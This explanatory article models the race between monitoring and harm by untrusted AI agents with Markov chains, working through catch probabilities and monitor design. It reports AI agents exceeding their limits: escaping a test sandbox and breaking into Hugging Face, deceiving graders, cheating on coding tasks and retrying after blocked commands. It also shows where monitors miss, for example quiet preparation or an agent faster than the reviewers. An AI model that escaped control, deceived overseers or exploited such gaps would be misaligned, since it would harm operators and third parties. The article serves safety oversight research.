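# Estimating whether monitoring catches a misaligned AI agent before it does harm: absorbing Markov chain models

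## The race between detection and harm

An absorbing Markov chain is a probability model of a process that moves through stages and eventually ends for good. Engineers have long used such models to predict whether a program will finish its work or fail. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to fit them to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, run commands and send messages over many steps with little human direction. An *untrusted agent* is an AI agent whose operators cannot rule out that it is pursuing harmful aims. Operators who still want to use it can add a *monitor*, which is a program, another model or a person that reviews the agent's actions and can raise an alarm. They could then use the chain to estimate how often monitoring would stop a harmful run before it does damage.

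An alarm helps only if it comes early enough. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the timing of alarms, cites an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration in July 2025. Its actions had looked harmless up to that point. The paper also describes two hypothetical detectors, each with 90% accuracy. One flags a 20-step run at step 4, with most of the harmful actions still to come, and the other flags it at the last step, when there is nothing left to prevent. Ordinary accuracy scores rate the two alike because they don't measure whether an effective stop comes before the harm once a harmful course has begun.

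An alert counts as effective detection only if it leads to the agent being stopped before it does harm. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By OpenAI's account, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, the alert that led to their discovery came about a week later, on July 19, and containment began on July 20. Two earlier alerts do not count as effective detection either, because they did not prevent the breach. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert over related activity in the same kind of test. Responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on July 5, the company took the compromised server offline. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7,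 and the agents found a new way out the next day.

### Review before and after an action

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the two basic forms of monitoring synchronous, where the monitor checks an action before it takes effect, and asynchronous, where the review happens afterwards.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a synchronous check. Before each of the coding agent's commands runs, a classifier examines it for signs of mass deletion, data theft or malicious code, and blocks it if it is risky. Such checks are becoming routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that the check is being extended to most of the company's apps, and reports that in testing it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

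Review after the fact is inherently slower. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. A monitoring model reads transcripts of what the agents have already done and flags suspicious passages, then human reviewers judge the flags and decide how to respond. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the flag is a false alarm. So even when everything goes to plan, up to an hour can pass between the flag and the pause. That may be fast enough to stop an intrusion that unfolds over days, and OpenAI believes its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it is much too slow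 to stop a quick attack. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 test attacks, all four AI models made their first successful exploit after roughly 30 seconds.

An operator can tolerate more delay if someone can undo the action. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, treats human reviewers as a queue and compares the expected wait with the time in which the action remains reversible. If the wait is longer, the system must refuse the action by default, because even a correct decision from a reviewer would come too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversible actions call for intervention while the agent is acting.

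Even when a monitor checks actions before they run, detection still has to come before harm, unless the check never misses. Harm usually takes several actions, and each action reviewed is another chance to end the run before the last one, so the race is measured in steps instead of hours. Blocking an action also does less than ending the run. When Anthropic's classifier refuses a command, the agent looks for another route, which helps an honest agent finish its work but also lets a dishonest one keep trying.

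### The two-rate formula

In the simplest useful model, detection occurs at a constant rate $d$ and harm at a constant rate $h$, both per hour. Detection here means an alarm that ends the run. Each rate is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

In any very short interval, the chances of detection and harm are in the proportion $d$ to $h$. If neither happens, the next interval offers exactly the same odds, and so on until one of them does. The probability that detection comes first, the *catch probability*, is therefore detection's share of the total rate:

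$$P(\text{stopped in time}) = \int_0^\infty d\,e^{-dt}\,e^{-ht}\,\mathrm{d}t = \frac{d}{d+h}$$

Inside the integral, $d\,e^{-dt}$ is the probability density of detection at time $t$, and $e^{-ht}$ is the probability that the harm has not happened by then.

If a monitor takes 5 hours on average to detect a harmful course of action, and that course takes 10 hours on average to cause harm, the monitor will probably catch it first. With constant rates, each rate is one divided by the mean time, so the detection rate $d$ is 0.2 per hour and the harm rate $h$ is 0.1 per hour. The catch probability is $d/(d+h) = 0.2/0.3$, or two thirds.

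A catch probability of two-thirds may seem low for a monitor that is, on average, twice as fast as the harm. But constant rates produce widely varying delays, so some harmful runs finish within the first hour and some detections take a whole day. Halving the mean detection time to 2.5 hours raises the catch probability to 80%. Reaching 95% requires a mean detection time of about 32 minutes, and 99% requires about 6 minutes.

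The formula also assumes that each run is observed until either detection or harm occurs. If recording stops after 8 hours in the example, detection has come first in about 61% of runs and harm in about 30%, and the remaining 9% are undecided. Counting the undecided runs as catches would put the catch probability at 70%. Excluding them gives two thirds, as the formula does, but only because both rates are constant.

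Three assumptions are already in that one line of algebra:

- **Constant rates.** The tenth hour must be as dangerous as the first, and the monitor no more likely to notice something then. AI research has already had one disappointment with this idea. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at ordinary tasks at a constant rate, which would give each agent a half-life, and concluded in 2026 that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. The paper adds a complication. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, also produces an apparent decline. Failing at a task is a different event from doing harm, but anyone who pools fast and slow attacks will meet the same ambiguity.
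- **Independence.** Knowing how long the harm would take must reveal nothing about how long detection would take. An agent that copies an entire database at once is both quick and conspicuous, while one that takes a few records a day is slow and quiet. If a set of runs contains both types, the two delays rise and fall together.
- **One attempt.** The race happens once. An agent that fails unnoticed and tries again next week has a better chance than the formula gives it.

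The shapes of the delay distributions matter as much as their averages. If detection always took exactly 5 hours and harm exactly 10, detection would always come first. With the same averages but enough variation in the delays, harm would sometimes come first.

### Three probabilities

A race model estimates only the catch probability, which is the chance that monitoring catches the agent before it does harm, given that it attempts harm. A two-thirds catch probability therefore doesn't measure how safe the agent is. That also depends on at least two other quantities: the probability that the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators would reject, and the probability that it attempts harm in a given run.

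The chance of harm in a run can be far lower than the chance that monitoring fails to stop an attempt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the operators put the chance of misalignment at 10%, and the chance that a misaligned agent attempts harm in a particular run at 5%. With a catch probability of two thirds, the chance of harm in that run from a misaligned agent is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1 in 600. If the true chance of misalignment is 1%, the chance of harm falls to 1 in 6,000, although the catch probability is still two thirds.

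A change in how often agents misbehave is just as easily mistaken for a change in how well monitoring works. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, cites a benchmark of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. When the testers let GPT-5 flag such a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 attempted to cheat far less often, but this doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught the remaining attempts, which could even be harder to catch.

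A catch probability can be defined without reference to why an agent attempts harm. Felicia and colleagues call an agent rogue if its actions depart from its authorized task in ways that cause or risk harm, whatever the motive. But motive can affect the result. In the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI attributes to agents hunting for the solutions to their test, the agents sometimes tried to deceive the evaluation's graders and wrote about it openly in their reasoning. A catch probability measured on agents like these would probably overstate the chance of catching one that hid its intentions.

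*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study of the same incident, shows where the catch probability would fit in a wider calculation. It multiplies five probabilities: that the agent games its task, escapes containment, finds usable access, persists, and goes undetected until there is an external effect. A race model would supply the last factor, which the study treats as a single number that doesn't depend on time.

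### From two rates to a chain

Real attacks happen in stages. An agent may look around, gain access it should not have, and prepare before it acts, and these stages differ in how dangerous and how visible they are. A *Markov chain* represents an attack as a set of states with a probability for each possible move between them. A *transient state* is a stage that the run eventually leaves for good. An *absorbing state* is one that the run never leaves, and this model has two, "stopped in time" and "harm done". The two-rate formula is the special case with a single transient state. Public-health modellers use a similar structure for HIV testing, where a patient ends up either diagnosed or lost to follow-up.

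The chain can also include the delay between an alarm and a stop as a transient state, "alarm raised, response pending." From there, the process can move to a stop, to harm, or back to undisturbed activity if the responders dismiss the alert, as happened with the June 27 alert.

The model is this simple because it assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next move depends only on the present state, not on how or how long ago the run reached it. The model therefore gives an agent that gained access in ten minutes the same chance, from then on, of being caught before it does harm as one that gained access after two days of failed attempts. This is doubtful, and how much it distorts the estimate depends on how well the chosen states capture what matters about the past.

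Real attacks by AI agents are too rare to provide estimates of the transition probabilities, so these have to come from *red-team data*, which are records of test runs in which people or models deliberately play a harmful agent under monitoring. Some existing datasets come close to this. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic check their monitors against synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of action a misaligned agent might take. Felicia and colleagues catalogued 127 patterns of security incident and used language models to write matched pairs of runs, one faithful and one rogue, marking the step at which the rogue run leaves its task. Such transcripts are useful for testing whether a monitor notices an attack, but they are a poor substitute for live runs when estimating whether it does so before harm occurs, because a written attack cannot respond to an alarm.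 GovAI also points out that results from synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

### Origins, and a missing study

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits absorbing Markov chains to records of AI agents at work. For the mathematics, it credits John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who published *Finite Markov Chains* in 1960, and Cheung, who later applied it to software reliability. *ChainWatch* (2026) adapts a model from computer intrusion detection in which the stages of an attack are hidden and the detector infers them from the agent's tool calls. Its designers chose the transition probabilities by judgment, pending data.

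As of early December 2026, no study appears to have fitted a chain with both detection and harm as end states to a deliberately harmful AI agent, though several come close. The chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* ends in success or failure at a task and has no monitor. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fits a chain to agents doing ordinary office and technical work, with a safety violation as the only end state. The study of the 400 test attacks used agents set to do harm and estimated transition probabilities between the phases of an attack, but it draws conclusions about detection from the timing of those phases and does not measure detection as a competing end state.

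Bouke's theoretical model comes closest to describing this race. In it, an agent makes repeated attempts, each of which can end in authorized completion, a voluntary stop or an escape from its permitted scope. The model also allows for a monitor that terminates the run. With constant hazards, the eventual probability of escape is the escape hazard divided by the sum of all the hazards. If the agent neither completes its task nor stops voluntarily, only escape and termination remain, and the probability reduces to the two-rate formula.

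Bouke could not find the evidence needed to fill in the model. In an audit of 102 safety evaluations and 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026, none recorded enough to estimate the whole process. Only 26 of the evaluations released even partial step-by-step records, and 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. Most reports of incidents during evaluations omitted the date of detection, so the delay before detection cannot be measured. GovAI asks companies to publish this delay between an attack and its detection.

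## Choosing the states and computing the probability of a catch

Before evaluators can fit a chain to red-team data, they have to decide what its states are. That choice can move the estimate by ten or twenty percentage points, as a small example with invented numbers shows. The attack in it has two stages. During *preparation*, the agent looks around, gathers access and sets up what it needs. During *execution*, it carries out the harmful act. At each step the run stays where it is or moves on, with these probabilities:

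| From | Preparation | Execution | Stopped in time | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Execution | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This chain is small enough to solve by hand. Steps in which the run stays in the same state delay the outcome but don't change its probability, so we can ignore them. A run that leaves preparation is caught with probability 1/3 and moves to execution with probability 2/3. A run that leaves execution is caught with probability 3/5 and otherwise causes harm. The probability of a catch is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/5, or 73.3%, and the remaining 26.7% of runs end in harm.

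### Which endings to allow

Evaluators have to tie each of the two end states, "stopped in time" and "harm done", to an event they can observe. If the harm is the theft of a database, for example, they must decide whether it happens when the first record leaves the network or when the last one does. Choosing the first record gives the monitor less time, which lowers the catch probability.

Some runs end with neither a catch nor harm. The agent may complete its assigned task or abandon the harmful plan, and Bouke's model includes both as separate endings. Suppose that at each preparation step the agent has a 5% chance of giving up for good, and that its chance of staying in preparation falls to 65%. Monitoring then stops 62.9% of runs, 22.9% end in harm, and 14.3% end with neither. The catch probability has dropped by ten points even though harm has become rarer, so with three possible endings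 it means little without the probability of harm.

A run that reaches its step limit halfway through preparation is a *censored run*, meaning that the recording stopped before the outcome. Running out of time does not count as an end state, because the step limit is a property of the test rather than of the agent.

If the agent can carry on after a blocked action, the block is not an end state either. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models a multi-step attack on a power grid in which a successful defence sends the attackers back to an earlier step or to the beginning. A monitor that refuses a command but lets the agent continue can be modelled the same way. If detection during execution only sends the agent back to preparation, the catch probability in the example falls from 73.3% to 55.6%. If detection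 during preparation also only blocks the agent, harm is the only end state left, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually reach it.

### Alarms that come too late

Planners of physical security have long distinguished between raising an alarm and catching an intruder. A Sandia National Laboratories training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), follows a saboteur who takes about 320 seconds to climb a wall, run to a reactor building and set explosives at the plutonium inside. The exercise uses a method that calculates the probability that the response force arrives before the intruders finish their task, according to *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*.

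The sensors in the exercise are certain to detect the saboteur by the last task. But the guards take 146 seconds on average to arrive, so an alarm is useful only if the saboteur needs longer than that to finish. The last sensor to meet this condition covers the run to the reactor building, when 164 seconds remain. The sensor on the building's doors is just as likely to detect the saboteur, but by then only 104 seconds remain. The probability of interruption is 54%.

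If the guards can respond in 90 seconds, the alarm at the doors becomes useful too, and the probability of a catch rises to 88% with the same sensors. Extra obstacles around the plutonium that add two minutes of delay raise it to 99%. Adding another sensor to the inner fence then leaves it at 99%.

The two-stage example shows the same effect when it includes the wait for a response. Suppose that after an alarm, the responders stop the run with probability 0.50 at each step, so they take two steps on average. Meanwhile the agent keeps moving from preparation to execution and from execution to harm with probability 0.20 per step, as before. An alarm still sounds before the harm in 73.3% of runs, but the responders stop only 59.2% of runs in time.

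This version needs two waiting states because the chance of preventing harm depends on the agent's stage when the alarm is raised. Responders prevent the harm after 92% of alarms raised during preparation and 71% of those raised during execution. A single "response pending" state would have to use one probability for both.

### Counting actions or hours

A step can be one action by the agent or a fixed amount of time, such as an hour. Counting actions works well when a monitor reviews each one before it takes effect. A fixed time is better when people read logs or answer alerts, because their pace doesn't depend on how busy the agent is. Either way, a step has to be short enough that detection and harm rarely both happen within it, because the chain records only one move per step and can't represent which came first.

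The unit chosen for a step doesn't affect the catch probability as long as the exit odds are right. If every step took an hour instead of a minute, the example would still give 73.3%. But the odds often depend on how fast the agent works relative to the monitor. Suppose reviewers read the logs at a fixed hourly pace and a new version of the agent works twice as fast. The chance of detection per action roughly halves, to 0.05 in preparation and 0.15 in execution, while the chances per action of moving on and of doing harm stay the same. The catch probability drops to 54.3%, although neither the monitoring nor the agent's plan has changed. An estimate based on actions therefore holds only for the agent speed at which evaluators measured it, unless the monitor speeds up with the agent.

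Security researchers have also used a third clock, the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. *Model-Based Evaluation* (2004), a survey by Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi, describes early work by Littlewood and colleagues that measured security this way. For an AI agent, effort could be the number of actions or the amount of computation. Effort is a reasonable measure of how hard an attack is, but it doesn't account for how long responders need to react.

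### How much history a state must carry

You can check whether a set of states satisfies the Markov property by imagining two runs in the same state and asking whether their full histories would give them different odds of what happens next. If one agent has triggered two warnings and the other none, reviewers may be watching the first more closely, so the two runs belong in different states.

A process that depends on its past can become a Markov chain if the modeller expands the set of states, as Outkin and colleagues note. The new states include the relevant history. For example, "preparation" might become "preparation, no warnings so far" and "preparation, one warning so far". Similarly, the states in some older security models tracked access and were based on maps of the privileges that an intruder could gain one after another.

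It is also worth recording whether the agent has everything in place and is waiting to act. Outkin and colleagues measure the share of time that attackers spend in this "ready" state, because the defender has no control over when they will strike. The two-stage example would count a waiting agent as still preparing, with a fixed 20% chance of moving on at each step, which poorly describes an agent that is holding back for the right moment.

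Each addition multiplies the number of states. Two stages, three levels of warning and two levels of access make 12 transient states. Adding the two end states gives up to 14 possible next states from each transient state. The probabilities of those 14 sum to 1, so only 13 need to be estimated, which makes as many as 156 across the whole chain, compared with four in the original example. Red-team runs are expensive, so a detailed chain can easily have states that almost no run has visited.

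### When states can be merged

Modellers can also go the other way and merge states. A chain is *lumpable* if they can do so without losing the Markov property. The condition is that all the states in a merged group have the same total probability of moving into each other group. In symbols, for any two states $i$ and $j$ in the same group and every group $G$,

$$\sum_{k\in G} p_{ik}=\sum_{k\in G} p_{jk}$$

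where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $k$. Each end state forms a group of its own, so the merged states must have the same chance of a stop and the same chance of harm.

Suppose the agent can steal files by uploading or emailing them. If both methods have a 30% chance of being stopped and a 20% chance of causing harm at each step, they can share the state "execution", even if the agent switches between them. They need separate states if the monitor is better at spotting uploads.

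Nicol and colleagues distinguish this exact merging from *aggregation*, which gives approximate results. They discuss both as ways to shrink models that are too large to compute. With AI agents, the reason to merge states is a shortage of data, so most merging in practice will be aggregation.

Averaging detection rates across different kinds of harmful runs can overstate the probability of a catch. Suppose half of all harmful runs prepare quietly, with a 2% chance of a catch per step, and half prepare noisily, with an 18% chance. Both kinds move on to execution with probability 0.20 per step. Averaging the two detection rates gives 10%, as in the original example, and a catch probability of 73.3%. The true probability is 71.3%, because quiet runs stay in preparation longer and so account for more of the steps the monitor reviews. Dividing the total number of catches during preparation by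 the total number of preparation steps would correct the error, giving a detection rate of 7.9% and a catch probability of 71.3%.

That correction works only for the same mix of runs. If the agent in use always prepares quietly, its catch probability is 63.6%, but a chain with a single preparation state does not show this. The most important differences to keep are therefore those an agent could exploit.

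### A precedent from computer security

Researchers in computer security faced many of these choices two decades ago. An *intrusion-tolerant system* is meant to keep providing its service, or shut down safely, even after an attacker has broken in. *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model* (2001), by Goseva-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues, describes such a system with nine states. The system starts out good, may become vulnerable, and comes under active attack when someone exploits the vulnerability. If it detects the attack, it enters a triage state and tries to recover or limit the damage. Triage can lead to full recovery, reduced service, a deliberate shutdown or failure. In the paper's diagram, the system signals the alarm in the failed state, after the defence has already failed.

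In *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems* (2004), Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues turned this kind of model into a chain with absorbing states. They used it to compute the probabilities of different types of security failure and the *mean time to security failure*, the average time before one of them occurs. Mean time to failure is still used, for instance in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025).

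Tanha, Hashim and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance*, work through the calculation for the control centre of an electricity grid. Their chain has ten states, four of them absorbing. For each transient state $i$, they find the expected number of visits $V_i$ before the system fails and multiply it by the average time per visit $h_i$:

$$\text{mean time to security failure}=\sum_i V_i h_i$$

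When the defences neutralize an intrusion, the system returns to its good state until the next one. If they neutralize a fraction $m$ of intrusions, the expected number of intrusions up to and including the fatal one is $1/(1-m)$, which is ten when $m$ is 90% and twenty when $m$ is 95%.

Failure is therefore certain eventually, and the chain is used to estimate when it will happen. In a single run of an AI agent, a stop is final, so the chain is used to estimate the probability that the stop comes before the harm. The two measures can also change independently. For example, mean time to failure gets longer if attackers break in less often, even if the defences don't stop a larger share of intrusions.

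The older model also shows why the choice of end states matters. Tanha and colleagues count a deliberate shutdown as a security failure because a grid's control centre has to keep running, but for an operator monitoring an untrusted agent, shutting the agent down before it does harm is a success.

The numbers in these models are less trustworthy than their structure. Tanha and colleagues report that their design lasts 17% longer than one earlier architecture and 2% longer than another as the probability of intrusion varies, but they took nearly all the average times per state from a previous paper. Nicol and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in applying methods from the study of accidental faults to deliberate attacks, because attacks depend on one another in ways that are hard to represent and attackers learn.

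Mean time to failure also ignores the cost of defence. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) uses three states: normal, under attack and failed. In this model, even with perfect detectors, countermeasures during an attack can cost more in the long run than the failures they prevent. Journal reviewers rejected the model in 2010 as oversimplified and of little practical relevance. They could say the same of the two-stage example here, but it is useful because anyone can follow every number in it.

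### The fundamental matrix

In larger chains, a run can return to earlier states and reach the same ending by countless routes, so tracing them by hand is no longer practical. Matrix algebra adds them all up at once. The method starts by splitting the table of probabilities in two. $Q$ holds the moves between transient states, and $R$ holds the exits to the end states:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.20\\0&0.50\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0\\0.30&0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

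The rows of $Q$ and $R$ stand for preparation and execution, in that order. The columns of $Q$ stand for the same two stages, and the columns of $R$ stand for "stopped in time" and "harm done".

Multiplying $Q$ by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and in general $Q^t$ gives the probability of being in each transient state after $t$ steps. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of steps that a run spends in each state, including the one it starts in:

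$$N=I+Q+Q^2+Q^3+\dots=(I-Q)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The second equality is the matrix version of the sum of a geometric series. Multiplying the series by $I-Q$ cancels every term except $I$, because $Q^t$ shrinks to zero when every run eventually ends. $N$ is called the *fundamental matrix*, and in the example it is

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}3.33&1.33\\0&2.00\end{pmatrix}$$

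The top row shows that a run starting in preparation spends an average of 3.33 steps there, which is one divided by the 30% chance of leaving at each step. It spends an average of 1.33 steps in execution, because two thirds of runs reach execution and those runs stay there for two steps on average. The sum, 4.67 steps, is the mean length of a run. The bottom row describes a run that starts in execution. Its first entry is zero because the run never goes back to preparation, and its second shows that the run lasts two steps on average.

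To end in a particular way, a run has to be in some transient state and take the exit from there. The expected number of steps in each state, multiplied by the chance per step of taking that exit, gives the expected number of exits of that kind. Since a run exits only once, this number is also a probability. In matrix form,

$$B=NR=\begin{pmatrix}0.733&0.267\\0.600&0.400\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is the probability of catching a run that starts in preparation, which is 3.33 × 0.10 + 1.33 × 0.30 = 0.333 + 0.400 = 0.733. More than half of the catches therefore come during execution, when the harmful act is already under way. The top right entry is the probability of harm, 1.33 × 0.20 = 0.267. A run that has reached execution has only a 60% chance of being caught and a 40% chance of ending in harm.

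With larger tables, the same two formulas produce the figures above for blocked actions and delayed responses. A third ending adds a column to $R$.

### What happens in short runs

The 73.3% describes runs that go on until something decides them. Many don't. An agent may have a limited number of steps for its task, or the evaluators may stop recording. For a limit of $n$ steps, the sum has to stop after $n$ terms:

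$$B_n=(I+Q+\dots+Q^{n-1})R=(I-Q^n)NR$$

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this formula for an agent's chance of completing a task within a given number of steps. In the monitoring example, it gives these results for runs that start in preparation:

| Steps | Stopped in time | Harm done | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 16.7% | 30.5% |
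| 10 | 69.6% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 73.2% | 26.6% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |

If the operators end every session after five steps and wipe whatever the agent has set up, the long-run figures for catches and harm are both too high. The monitor catches 52.8% of harmful runs instead of 73.3%, and the chance of harm is 16.7% instead of 26.7%. The time limit stops the remaining runs before either outcome. If the agent can instead leave its preparations in place and continue in the next session, those runs are not stopped for good, and the long-run figures apply.

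Short tests can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose evaluators stop every run after five steps but want to know what will happen in longer ones. If they count every run without harm as a success for the monitor, they estimate the probability of a catch at 83.3%. If they drop the unresolved runs, they get 76.0%, which is still too high because the monitor can catch a run from the first step, while harm takes at least two, so the early results contain too many catches. Dropping unresolved runs did not bias the estimate in the two-rate model, because the odds of a catch versus harm were the same at every step.

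Runs still unresolved after five steps are also more dangerous than new ones. About 45% of them have reached execution, and monitoring would eventually catch only 67.4% of all the unresolved runs.

### Where better detection helps most

Suppose the operators can double the monitor's detection rate in one of the two stages. Doubling it in preparation raises the chance of a catch per step from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the chance of staying from 0.70 to 0.60, which raises the overall catch probability from 73.3% to 80.0%. Doubling it in execution raises the chance of a catch per step from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers the chance of staying from 0.50 to 0.20, which raises the overall catch probability to 83.3%.

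The difference comes from the exit odds. To do harm, the agent has to get through both stages undetected. Before any doubling, two thirds of runs get through preparation, and two fifths of those get through execution. Doubling detection in preparation reduces the two thirds to one half, which prevents a quarter of the harm. Doubling it in execution reduces the two fifths to one quarter, which prevents three eighths of the harm. Doubling prevents more harm in the stage where detection already accounts for a larger share of the exits.

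But doubling adds 10 percentage points per step in preparation and 30 in execution, which may not be equally easy. For equal additions, the expected number of steps in each stage matters more. If the chance of a catch in state $i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, at the expense of the chance of staying there, the catch probability for a run starting in state $s$ rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,N_{si}\,(1-b_i)$$

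where $N_{si}$ is the expected number of steps in state $i$ and $b_i$ is the catch probability from there. An extra catch is worth something only if the run would otherwise have ended in harm, which is why the formula multiplies by $1-b_i$. For preparation, the result is 3.33 × 0.267, or 0.89 points for every point of added detection. For execution it is 1.33 × 0.40, or 0.53 points. Runs that reach execution are more dangerous, but the monitor gets far fewer chances to catch them there.

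For larger changes, dividing by $1+\varepsilon N_{ii}$ makes the result exact. An extra 10 points per step raises the catch probability to 80.0% if the operators add them in preparation and to 77.8% if they add them in execution. Doubling gives the opposite ranking. Which stage is better to improve therefore depends on the resources an improvement requires in each.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a related formula for changes in the transitions between transient states. The formula holds the exits to success fixed, so it needs an extra term when a better monitor changes those exits. The paper recommends using such calculations to screen for changes that deserve a new round of tests. Outkin and colleagues do something similar for network defence, comparing the steps of an attack by how much improving detection at each one would reduce the attackers' success.

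These results assume that the additional catches come from steps in which nothing else would have happened. With a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect, some of the additional catches would instead replace a move to execution or the harm itself. If they replace every other outcome in proportion to its probability, the probability of a catch is 81.2% when detection doubles in preparation and 89.3% when it doubles in execution. Adding 10 points to detection in execution gives 80.0%, still less than the 81.2% from adding 10 points in preparation. These percentages differ from the earlier results by up to six points, but both rankings stay the same. That fits the view of Nicol and colleagues that most quantitative security models are more useful for deciding how to improve a system than for stating exactly how secure it is.

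## When delays are not exponential

The two-rate formula assumes constant rates, which makes both delays *exponential*, but few real delays are. In an exponential delay, short waits are the most common, and the time already waited doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to last.

Delays are not exponential when reviews start only after a session ends. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, OpenAI built a system on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. Such a system has a detection rate of zero while a session is running, so any harm done halfway through a four-hour session comes before the review. An exponential delay with a mean of 15 minutes, starting when the session ends, would wrongly put 13.5% of reviews more than 30 minutes after the session ends.

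An alert that needs human attention may be answered within minutes on a quiet day but wait for days during a crisis. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016), an analysis of 60,767 security incidents at a large US organization, mentions an Internet company where more than five expert engineers spent a week deploying patches for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. This delayed the company's normal handling of incidents. A model with a single average response rate would overestimate delays on quiet days and underestimate them during a week like that.

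Harm often takes several steps, and their times add up. In an example from *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, 2014), bank robbers have to break in, open the safe and escape, in that order. If an AI agent takes 10 hours on average to cause harm, and the harm occurs at a constant rate, 9.5% of unmonitored runs cause harm within the first hour. If the same 10-hour average is split across four equal stages, fewer than 0.1% do, because all four would have to go unusually fast.

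### Building a delay out of phases

A *phase-type distribution* is the distribution of the time that a continuous-time Markov chain takes to reach an end state. Its *phases* are the chain's transient states. The chain leaves each phase at a constant rate, but the total time need not be exponentially distributed.

The simplest example is the *Erlang distribution*, in which the process goes through several phases in a row, all with the same rate. The four-stage harm above has an Erlang distribution with four phases. In a *Coxian distribution*, the phases also come in a fixed order, but the process can finish from any of them. This would suit an attack in which the agent sometimes finds a password in a file and can skip the remaining preparation. For the human queue, a better choice is a *hyperexponential distribution*, in which the process starts in one of several phases, some fast and some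 slow, and finishes when that phase ends.

Extra phases keep the model Markovian, so all the matrix algebra still works. The model doesn't need to track elapsed time because the current phase is enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. In the four-stage example, a run that has lasted a long time has probably reached a late phase, where harm is close.

Phase-type distributions are also easy to combine. The sum, minimum and maximum of independent phase-type delays are themselves phase-type, as is a mixture of them (reviewed in Slud and Suntornchost, 2013, *Parametric survival densities from phase-type models*). Arnold and colleagues use the sum for successive attack steps, the maximum for steps that can happen in any order but must all succeed, and the minimum for alternative routes to the same goal.

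A race between detection and harm ends when either one occurs. The modeller represents the race with one transient state for each pairing of a detection phase with a harm phase, so three detection phases and four harm phases give 12 transient states. A delay with a constant rate has only one phase, so it doesn't increase the number of states.

### The formulas for several endings

An ordinary phase-type distribution has a single end state and describes only how long the process takes. Qiao, Surya and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data*, work with an extension that also records how the process ends. Statisticians speak of *competing risks* when a process has several possible endings and only the first to occur is observed. Three objects define the model:

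- The starting vector $a$ is a row of probabilities, one for each phase in which the run can begin.
- The matrix $T$ holds the rates of moving between phases. Each diagonal entry is negative and equals minus the total rate of leaving that phase.
- The matrix $D$ holds the exit rates, with a row for each phase and a column $D_k$ for each ending $k$.

Every row of $T$ and the matching row of $D$ together sum to zero, since whatever leaves a phase has to go somewhere. The probability that the run eventually ends in $k$ is

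$$P(\text{ending } k)=-a\,T^{-1}D_k$$

The matrix $-T^{-1}$ is the continuous-time counterpart of the fundamental matrix, with the expected hours in each phase in place of the expected steps.

If the run has only $u$ hours, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{ending } k \text{ by time } u)=-a\,(I-e^{Tu})\,T^{-1}D_k$$

The matrix exponential $e^{Tu}$ replaces the $Q^n$ used when the chain moved in steps. Its entries are the probabilities of being in each phase after $u$ hours without having reached an ending. As $u$ grows, these probabilities shrink to zero and we recover the first formula.

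Suppose harm needs four stages of 2.5 hours on average, so that the agent finishes each at a rate of 0.4 per hour, and detection has a constant rate of 0.2 per hour. The run starts in the first stage, so $a=(1,0,0,0)$, and the other two objects are

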